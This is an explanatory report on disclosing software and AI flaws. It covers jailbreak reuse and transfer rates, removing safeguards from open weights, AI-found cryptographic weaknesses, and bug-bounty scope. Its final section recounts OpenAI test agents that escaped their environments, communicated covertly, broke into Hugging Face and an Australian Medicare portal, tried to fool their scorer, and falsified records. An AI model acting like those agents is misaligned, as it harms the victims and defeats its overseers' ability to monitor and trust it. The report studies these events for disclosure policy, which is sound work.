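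Researchers have estimated how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) describes work by the RAND Corporation, a research institute that had rare access to a private collection of these flaws. RAND estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 6% of them within a year, and that the average flaw stayed secret for nearly seven years. Herr, Schneier and Morris used public bug records for browsers and Android and estimated 15% to 20% a year. Both estimates may be right for the flaws they cover, because professionals keep flaws that they expect to be hard to find, while a public bug tracker includes many easy ones.

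A 6% rediscovery rate gives some support to secrecy, but rediscovery is only part of the risk of withholding a flaw. Others can also steal a tool that exploits it, as happened with EternalBlue, or reconstruct the tool after seeing it used. Symantec reported in 2019 that a hacking group it called Buckeye, which others link to China, had used versions of NSA tools since at least March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably reconstructed them after observing an attack. For a well-guarded collection, rediscovery may be the smaller part of the risk.

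### How WikiLeaks handled Vault 7

Unlike the Shadow Brokers, WikiLeaks held back working attack code when it began publishing Vault 7 on March 7, 2017. Vault 7 was a collection of files about the CIA's hacking tools that Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, had taken. WikiLeaks published manuals, notes and descriptions, with more than 8,000 documents in the first batch. Two days later its founder, Julian Assange, offered to give technology companies the technical details privately so that they could write fixes. *Motherboard* reported that WikiLeaks attached conditions, including a 90-day deadline, and that the companies were slow to agree.

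The documents revealed a good deal even without the code. Cisco, which makes network equipment, studied them and announced on March 17 that it had found a critical flaw in 318 models, mostly network switches. It had no patch yet. On April 10 an independent researcher, Artem Kondratenko, published working attack code developed from the public description. Cisco released patches in May. So for about a month, anyone could attack those switches with a ready-made tool, although WikiLeaks had never released one.

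No outbreak like WannaCry followed Vault 7. Withholding the code probably helped, but the nature of the tools may also have mattered. Many of the CIA's tools targeted one person's phone or computer, sometimes required an agent with physical access, and couldn't spread by themselves. EternalBlue was unusually well suited to mass attacks. The comparison supports redaction but doesn't show how much harm it prevented.

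### Published jailbreaks

Knowing about a flaw in an AI system is nearly enough to exploit it. A jailbreak is ordinary text, so anyone who reads the full prompt can use it without programming skill. That person may also not be an attacker in the usual sense.

People reuse jailbreaks that others post. Shen and colleagues, in *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that circulated on Reddit, Discord and other sites over the year to December 2023. They found 28 accounts that kept improving such prompts for more than 100 days. The five most effective prompts succeeded on about 95% of forbidden requests to the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models of the time, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. So a public jailbreak can keep working for months, even when the developer runs the model on its own servers.

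The amount of harm that follows is much less certain. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that some hackers had tried and failed to get things like malware from its Gemini model by pasting in publicly available jailbreaks with minor changes. Souly and colleagues, who built a test called StrongREJECT, found that many published jailbreaks worked far less well than their inventors had claimed, and that a model often gave poorer answers when a jailbreak got past its refusal. So a count of successful jailbreaks overstates the danger to some extent. But Google could only report the attempts it noticed, and a jailbreak that gets a poor answer from a weak model may get a useful one from a strong model.

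Some jailbreaks also work across different developers' models. Zou and colleagues (2023) prepared attack text using openly available models and tried it on commercial ones. With several attempts, it worked on 88% of harmful requests to GPT-3.5, 54% to GPT-4 and 2% to Claude 2. These models are long out of date, but the spread in the results shows that whoever finds a transferable flaw can't tell from one system how badly it affects the others, and has to test them or warn all their developers. The team told the affected companies before publishing. Blocking the published text was easy, but it left the underlying weakness in place, and others could prepare new text in the same way.

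The best measurements of imitation come from studies of news coverage of suicide. A 2020 review of these studies by Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues in the *BMJ* found that deaths by suicide rose by about 13% in the weeks after reports of a celebrity's suicide, and that deaths by the same method rose by about 30% when the reports named the method. Guidelines for journalists therefore advise leaving the method out. The finding is directly relevant to chat records in which a chatbot discussed suicide with a user. It may be less relevant to other behavior, though users of X did imitate one another's requests for Grok to undress people in photographs. A news report can establish that a chatbot did something dangerous without printing the prompts that led to it.

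### Why nobody can recall open weights

A developer can change a hosted model for every user at once, but can't do this with open weights, where it publishes the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can download these and run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't see what they do with it, update their copy or cut off their access. They can also remove the model's safeguards with further training, which costs very little compared with building the model.

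In 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA model and offered it only to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but the model kept circulating. Even if a developer later releases a safer version, the old one still works, and people who want to misuse it have no reason to upgrade.

For open-weight models, the harmful behavior may never fully stop, so an embargo would have no natural end. Hospitals, schools and small companies build services on these models, and no one has a list of them all. They can add filters or switch to another model only if they hear about the problem, and a public warning may be the only way to reach them. A sensible warning would describe the kind of failure, the affected versions and the precautions, but leave out the prompts. Withholding the prompts mainly keeps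 them from casual users, since a determined attacker can test a private copy of the model for as long as they like.

### Announcing a danger without the method

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI tried this on a much larger scale. They announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery, and the names of the affected algorithms.

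Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes in detail how a Claude model helped weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and improve an attack on a reduced version of AES, a very common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details endangered nobody. But the December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, and replacing it takes far longer than installing a patch.

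Parts of the secret had been coming out for a week before the statement. Over the last weekend of November, an Anthropic engineer shared a link to a statement that did not exist yet, on the website of a new group of 21 cryptographers (CircleID, *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*). By Monday, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). The same day, Anthropic published an unrelated and purely theoretical result about newer encryption standards, and a news report revealed that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop using AI on problems that might break encryption. The report's list of those problems, quoted in *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026), includes discrete logarithms,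 the kind of problem on which elliptic-curve cryptography depends.

On December 2 the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics, and cited discoveries by AI companies. Officials said the same day that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a post by Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. The NSA's guidance still accepted RSA as a stopgap. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was.

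The target did not stay hidden for long because the NSA had to tell operators what to look for. Its list included all elliptic curves except two large ones. Within hours, Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded that 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than expected. These include P-256, which many websites use to prove their identity. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure because earlier NSA guidance had already specified the larger curves and RSA, so the list might have looked the same without a new attack.

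That was a fair objection on December 2, but later evidence favors Valsorda. Schneier (2026) first drew the same inference from the list in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, then added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, which to cryptographers means weaker than it should be. Google then announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that from March 15, 2027, Chrome would stop trusting certificate authorities (the companies that vouch for websites) whose keys use P-256. Google gave no technical reason, but it is hard to see why it would single out that curve at such short notice without one. By December 5, Cook (2026) was writing in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* about how strong such curves would be if the rumors were true.

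Keeping the method secret worked better. According to int08h, no public paper had described the attack as of December 4. But because of the announcement, attackers with a capable model now know that a search is likely to succeed and roughly where to look. The companies may also have withheld their discovery dates because those could have hinted at how much effort the search takes.

The announcement also did harm unrelated to attackers. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell to a two-year low, Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*, while shares in cybersecurity companies rose. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, blames the lack of detail for "increasingly dire speculation", including fears for banks and large parts of the internet. Some of this was avoidable. Once the government's advice pointed to particular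 curves, refusing to name them protected very little, and saying plainly which algorithms were safe for now would have spared RSA users a week of worry. The companies and the government didn't issue a clearer statement until Saturday, after three days of guesswork, and it still named no algorithm.

However, the warning also prompted people to act. Eight large technology companies endorsed the faster switch, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switches up by several years, to the first half of 2027. Within hours of the NSA's warning, coins in four bitcoin wallets that had been inactive since the currency's first year were moved to safer address formats, though nobody can be sure why. Private notice alone could hardly have produced this response, because millions of people must replace the old cryptography.

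The method may not stay secret for long. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months. They did not say whether these were the same weaknesses, but others with similar models may well find some too. Schneier expects OpenAI's pause on such research to help for a few months, until open-source models catch up. Chrome's change takes effect 102 days after Google announced it.

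## Does the software process work for AI behavior?

Coordinated disclosure in software assumes that engineers can reproduce a defect on demand and remove it with a patch. They often can't do either with misbehavior by an AI model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates the difference with a spam filter. Everyone expects the filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed email is of little use, and even thousands of misses may require only new training data. A report of an easy way to get past the filter, however, is valuable. Some failures are unacceptable even once. For cases in between, someone has to decide how many failures count as a flaw, which is rarely necessary with ordinary software.

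### A chatbot that encourages self-harm

Suppose a company runs a companion chatbot on a language model that it licenses from a larger developer. A client tells a psychologist about a troubling exchange with the chatbot. The psychologist suspects that late in some long conversations, the chatbot stops steering distressed users toward help and starts encouraging self-harm.

The client's conversation proves that this happened once, but it is private, and the psychologist heard about it only because it went badly. With enough users, even a very safe chatbot will produce a few dreadful conversations, so the company could dismiss one transcript as part of its normal error rate. The psychologist therefore plays an invented user in 200 long test conversations, and the chatbot encourages self-harm in six (3%). With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.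 Many professional testers would have missed the problem. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail, concentrates on the model and neglects what emerges from its interactions with users.

The right recipient for the report may be unclear. The chatbot company controls the instructions and filters, the larger developer controls the model, and the psychologist may not know which model it is. The recipient then has to confirm the problem. At a 3% failure rate, an engineer who runs ten long conversations has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74), and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. The company may also have updated the model in the meantime. Users of a hosted service usually can't see which version they have, as Cattell and colleagues point out, and can't reproduce a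 problem after a fix.

Severity is also harder to agree on, because one reviewer may read a reply as encouragement and another as clumsy sympathy. The CVE program defines a vulnerability by its effect on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. The chatbot has compromised none of these, so the flaw may not qualify for a CVE number. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021), Spring, Galyardt and colleagues at CERT/CC asked, as a thought experiment, what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. In 2024, Cattell and colleagues counted only two CVE numbers for machine-learning systems.

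The software process fits AI behavior worst at the repair stage. The company has no faulty line of code to correct. It can retrain the model, add a filter or cut long conversations short, but each will probably make the behavior rarer without ending it. Checking the result takes more testing than finding the flaw did. If the behavior appears in 3% of conversations and retraining doesn't change that, 100 test conversations will still all come out clean about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, a tester who sees no failures in *n* conversations can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 clean conversations.

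Suppose the company does all this and cuts the rate from 3% to 0.3%. If distressed users have 20,000 long conversations with the chatbot each day, the number that go wrong falls from 600 to 60. That reduction is substantial, so the measured correction time would end there, but hardly anyone would want the company to close the case. A deadline for this kind of flaw therefore needs a target rate as well as a date.

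A later update can also bring the behavior back, so Cattell and colleagues want vendors to keep the evidence from each accepted report and retest at intervals. Software teams already rerun old tests on new versions, but those tests either pass or fail. Retesting for this behavior requires thousands of long conversations with every new model and a reliable way to grade them.

The usual argument for an embargo is weaker here than in software, because this chatbot can do harm without anyone attacking it. Its users are in danger whether or not anyone publishes, and a plain warning would let them or their families stop relying on it in a crisis. The psychologist could issue this warning early and send the details only to the companies. The main risk is that the report is unfounded, which can damage trust in a system that works, so the 200 test conversations are as important for justifying the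 warning as for fixing the chatbot.

The software disclosure process works reasonably well when an AI flaw resembles a software flaw. For example, researchers who found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT told OpenAI privately and published only after the standard 90 days. Like many software flaws, this one leaked data, and an attacker could trigger it on purpose.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure and its first trial

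When a software company rejects a flaw report, the finder can usually only go public and argue. Cattell and colleagues think this works badly for AI, because outsiders can't easily tell a real flaw from a biased sample, and the vendor may have the only data that would show which it is. Under their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data and rule for either side. The panel judges the behavior against the model card, a document in which the developer states the system's purpose and limits.

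That standard gives developers a reason to promise little. The maker of the companion chatbot could write that it is not for people in crisis, and then reject the psychologist's report as out of scope. The proposal partly addresses this with a "common use" clause, which puts a use of a general-purpose system in scope once enough people use it that way, even if the developer never intended it. The clause would help the psychologist if many users confide in the chatbot when distressed, but the proposal doesn't specify how many users are enough, and the company has the usage figures.

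*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a live trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, running with a safety filter called WildGuard. They produced 200 reports and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Volunteers spoke up for participants, but the judges came from the institute and its safety partner, so the event didn't really test an independent panel.

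Most participants were used to software, where one working attack proves a flaw. They submitted single prompts that had produced a harmful answer, and the judges returned most of them because one bad answer might only reflect the model's known failure rate. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so the judges stopped paying for single prompts at the end of the first day. One security engineer found the changing rules frustrating but learned to build systematic evidence and left with $2,350.

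The trial suggests that outsiders can learn to report AI behavior well with coaching, but coaching is expensive. McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. Some reports needed a legal expert, and others depended on whether a chemical was dangerous. The company would need clinicians to judge reports about the companion chatbot. It would also have to deal with AI-written reports, which had not yet overwhelmed maintainers in 2024.

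Some corrections changed only the documentation. One participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, sometimes with invented content, and the judges changed the model card to say that the model was not for legal advice. This may keep careful users out of trouble, but it doesn't change the model's answers, and a similar disclaimer would do very little for someone in crisis.

### One report, many developers

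If the psychologist tries the same conversations on three rival chatbots and two of them fail in the same way, two more companies need to know. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Appel and 32 co-authors, proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center for such cases. People who find flaws would send it a standard report, and it would alert the affected developers, the companies that host their models, the makers of apps that use them, and government agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the length of the delay and handle requests to extend it. Longpre and Appel argue that the person who finds a flaw can't notify everyone alone, because many companies don't disclose that their products use an AI model.

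FLARE-AI, the reporting form introduced in June 2026, does part of this job. Before building it, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems run by developers, security organizations and incident databases. Only three let the reporter stay anonymous, nine allow public disclosure, and eight coordinate with other organizations. Their forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues also found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

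These counts describe forms the team examined between July 2025 and January 2026, and some have since changed. Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure form was one of the three that allowed anonymity. By May 7, 2026, Anthropic had closed its separate disclosure program to new reports and was sending finders to its bug bounty, which pays for reports (Anthropic, 2026).

Someone using FLARE-AI fills in at least six fields, and the system suggests recipients based on the affected model. The reporter can then send the same report to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases, or download it. By default the system keeps no copy, which limits what a thief could steal. FLARE-AI also connects to the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC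 experts review the reports, arrange disclosure among affected companies where warranted, and can issue CVE numbers.

Child sexual abuse material needs a separate reporting route because even possessing it can be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database offered guidance on this, although Google's program sends reporters to a separate form for illegal content. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs anyone who answers yes to the authorities.

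It is too early to say whether FLARE-AI gets flaws fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes with security researchers, but left its effect on reporting rates and how reports are handled to future work. FLARE-AI should at least shorten the wait before the second and third developers hear of a flaw, though they still decide how to respond.

### What developers agree to hear about

Many AI vendors have no channel for receiving reports, or don't want reports about behavior. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) searched for the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They checked vendor websites, bounty platforms and search engines, and analyzed the 168 documents they found. The other 96 vendors, or 36%, had no reporting channel, not even a contact address for security reports. Only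 48 of the 264 mentioned AI flaws.

The policies that did mention them were much more welcoming to attacks on data than to harmful answers:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection (hidden text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 |

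Of all the vendors, 5% accepted reports about content safety, such as discriminatory, toxic or false output, but such problems made up 41% of about 320 publicly reported incidents involving companies in the sample. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because the incidents come largely from news reports, which overrepresent this kind of harm, and because a vendor whose policy doesn't mention AI may still act on a report. For example, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched AI flaws even though its policy didn't mention them.

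Vendors have a serious argument for keeping behavior out of these programs. Google says that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". A chatbot that can discuss despair can also discuss it badly, and no patch can remove only the second ability. OpenAI said that problems with a model's behavior were not separate bugs that it could fix directly, and Meta excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* also exclude harmful uses of AI that other tools already make possible. Piao and colleagues note, in the vendors' favor, that nobody expects a spell-checker to refuse to correct an abusive letter.

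The spell-checker comparison doesn't help a companion chatbot much, because the chatbot writes the harmful words itself. Piao and colleagues reply to the broader argument that these companies are in effect admitting to selling products they can never fix, at least not directly. Safeguards can still improve, and companies can track harmful behavior even when they don't pay for reports of it.

The DEF CON trial supports both sides. The rush of $50 jailbreaks shows why a company wouldn't want to pay for every bad answer. But while working through the reports, the judges discovered an ordinary configuration error. They had expected WildGuard to guarantee a refusal whenever it detected harm. Instead, it prompted OLMo to answer again with added instructions to refuse, which made jailbreaks easier. Nobody could have known in advance that this error contributed to some of the failures, so calling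 a failure "inherent" is a poor reason to refuse a report before investigating it.

### How far bounties had widened by late 2026

Developers have started paying for reports of some safety flaws. OpenAI's first bug bounty, launched in 2023, excluded the content of model responses unless they had a security impact, TechTarget reported. By March 2026 that program had rewarded 409 security vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic offered bounties for safety flaws earlier than OpenAI did. In August 2024 it offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks, which work across many topics. In 2025 it raised the maximum to $25,000 for jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

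Google, by contrast, excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues from the AI bug bounty program it announced in October 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. It wants users to report bad content through the product, with details of the model and context. That is sensible for retraining, since many ordinary user reports are a better guide to how often a problem occurs than a few prize-winning ones. But it leaves the finder without the deadline and negotiated publication that make coordinated disclosure work.

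OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty on March 25. It mainly covers agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. It pays when an attacker's text can hijack an agent at least 50% of the time. Jailbreaks remain out of scope. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private program and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Participants must sign a nondisclosure agreement, so they may no longer be able to threaten to publish, a threat that did much to get software companies to fix flaws.

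| Program | Who can take part | Would it pay for the self-harm flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's jailbreak bounties, 2024 and 2025 | Invited researchers | No |
| Google's AI program, October 2025 | Anyone | No, but users can report it in the product |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Anyone | Possibly, case by case |
| OpenAI's biology program, July 2026 | Accepted applicants | No |

Bounties had expanded mostly to hijacked agents and weapons, where there is an attacker and a judge can verify success. If the chatbot were OpenAI's, the psychologist's best chance would be the case-by-case clause in the company's safety program. Under that clause, OpenAI asks for a direct path to user harm, which the test conversations might show, and for "actionable, discrete remediation steps", which are very hard for an outsider to supply without seeing the training data, the filters or the instructions.

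## What happened when OpenAI reported its own agents' break-ins in 2026?

A developer that reports a flaw in its own system avoids most of the difficulties outsiders have, because it has the logs, knows which model was running, and can switch the model off. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI learned that AI agents it was testing had left their test environments and broken into other organizations' computers, so it had to tell the victims.

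OpenAI reported two break-ins by its agents, one much sooner than the other. In July, it notified Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, one day after linking its agents to an attack there. In September, it told an Australian government agency about the other break-in, which it had known about for at least four weeks. OpenAI had found the Australian break-in while checking old records after the attack on Hugging Face.

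### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 10 and 13, during an internal test of how well the models could hack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, cut off the agents' access on July 13, and announced on July 16 that an AI agent had compromised its systems. OpenAI didn't yet know its own models were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on July 19 led its staff to discover strange activity on the company's own network. They connected this to the attack the next day, and OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on July 21.

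OpenAI notified Hugging Face very quickly, one day after recognizing that its own agents were responsible. But the attack had ended eight days before the notice, so the notice did nothing to stop it. The notice mainly helped Hugging Face by identifying the attacker. Hugging Face's announcement probably helped OpenAI's investigators too, by giving them a known attack to compare with their records.

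OpenAI's correction time is longer, at about eight weeks, if what one of its teams saw in late May counts as notice to a party able to act. That team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, and it later rebuilt the affected service. The people leading that response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, and testing resumed. OpenAI didn't begin stopping the test runs until July 19.

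In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, and said that OpenAI's own security team had discovered the activity internally. Both claims were true, but OpenAI left out that its discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, and that a team had seen warning signs in May.

More details came out over the next five weeks, partly under outside pressure. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding a fuller account and that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date. The next day, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others to study, according to IT Pro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

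On July 28 OpenAI added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests, and described these as "a small number of cases". By October it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. The two figures don't count quite the same thing, and the July statement may well have matched what OpenAI knew then. Still, it is safer to treat a developer's early count of victims as a minimum.

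The technical report came out on August 26, 36 days after the first statement. In the accompanying post, OpenAI disclosed the May sightings and admitted that it hadn't run its usual monitoring of the agents' reasoning during these tests. It estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also revealed that some agents had copied private test data into a public dataset. It deserves some credit for these disclosures, because the facts were embarrassing and outsiders could hardly have established most of them. However, in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed to matters that the company still hadn't disclosed.

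### What METR could see

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the evidence. On July 29 it agreed terms with METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the conditions of the investigation.

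The investigators could answer seven agreed questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they worked together, whether they hid their actions, and whether the test itself had encouraged the behavior. OpenAI chose the period, from June 26 to July 13. The terms excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company had investigated, and whether agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face.

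METR's period left out a lot. OpenAI dates the first message on the board to May 12, 45 days before it began. After the period ended, the agents spent another six days breaking further into OpenAI's own network.

Within those limits, METR had very good access. It received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. At first it had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that its data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Some of these were already in the first set. METR traced a sample of messages back to their senders and estimated that it now had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

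OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. OpenAI allowed only 30 quotations from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private report had more than 100. In return, METR could tell readers whether the removals mattered. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

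The investigation showed that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The public had previously thought that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The other was the motive. In its July statement, OpenAI described models determined to steal the solutions to a test. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, often because their assigned tasks were impossible. Guarding the answers more closely would do little to stop agents that cheat because they can't pass honestly, but removing impossible tasks might help a good deal.

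METR was less sure of these findings than it would have been in a simpler case. The transcripts were so long that it had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled METR. About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that the agents had falsified, although every case METR found was a small, obvious experiment.

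A subtler problem was that METR needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate, which gave it a reason to avoid offending the company. METR acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and said this had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. The relationship was also sensitive inside OpenAI, where communication with METR figured in a dispute over the dismissal of three safety researchers in October. The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation.

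### Ninety-seven days at the Medicare portal

By the time METR made its last visit in mid-August, OpenAI had recorded another break-in, this time at Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

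Much of the timeline comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament on November 23, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. As Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts, the agent's task was to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal before dawn on June 19, Australian time. (It was still June 18 in the United States, which is why some reports count one day more.)

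| What happened | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous step | Who was responsible for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | | |
| OpenAI has a record of the break-in | By August 12 | 54 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | September 10 | 29 | OpenAI |
| Agency staff see the email | September 11 | 1 | Services Australia, and OpenAI's choice of inbox |
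| Agency staff confirm the vulnerability | September 15 | 4 | Services Australia |
| Prime minister's office and national cyber officials have been told | About September 19 | 4 | Australian government |
| Prime minister tells the public | September 24 | 5 | Australian government |

OpenAI therefore accounts for 83 of the 97 days between the break-in and the public announcement. For up to 54 of those days, it didn't know about the break-in. It found out only during a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so better monitoring in June could have saved most of that time.

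The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that the company had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before contacting anyone. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon now thought it was better to tell victims early, even with partial information. OpenAI had some reason to wait, since a vague or mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time, but it could have named the portal and the date within a day and sent the analysis later. It had done much the same for Hugging Face three weeks earlier, when it published preliminary findings and kept investigating.

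OpenAI then emailed its notice to an inbox where members of the public report security problems. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on September 10, but staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email at 2:12 p.m. on September 11, about 36 hours later. OpenAI had better contacts in the government. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the break-in.

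The email described a "security vulnerability", and the agency handled it as one. Its staff began checking the claim on Monday, September 14, after the weekend, and confirmed it the next day. Four days is a reasonable time for checking an ordinary tip from a stranger, but this was also an incident, in which someone else's system had already broken in and taken data. The agency would probably have responded faster if the subject line had made this clear and the email had been copied to the country's cyber authorities.

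The Australian government was also slow. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber defense agency, on September 15. But the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after OpenAI's email. The email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until September 22, 12 days after the email.

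The tabled messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready. Coordinated disclosure ordinarily deals with this by fixing a date in advance. A fixed date is more important when a developer reports on its own agents, because the developer both found the vulnerability and caused the incident. It may want to publish early to appear candid or late to avoid blame, and neither motive has much to do with when the portal will be safe. In the end, the government went first. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the break-in on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

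The privacy damage appears to have been small. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, including parts of the portal's program files and settings, and left a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, personal information or login details, deleted anything, or set up continuing access. Albanese said the government did not believe at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Both assurances depended partly on OpenAI's logs, which outsiders couldn't inspect freely.

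The number of affected government sites was less certain. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that the agent might have compromised three other government systems. By the October 6 hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

OpenAI apologized on September 28. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company admitted that its models had accessed government websites without authorization and that it "should have handled our response better". It promised money for Australian cyber defenses and a local response task force, while the government considered whether the break-in had been illegal.

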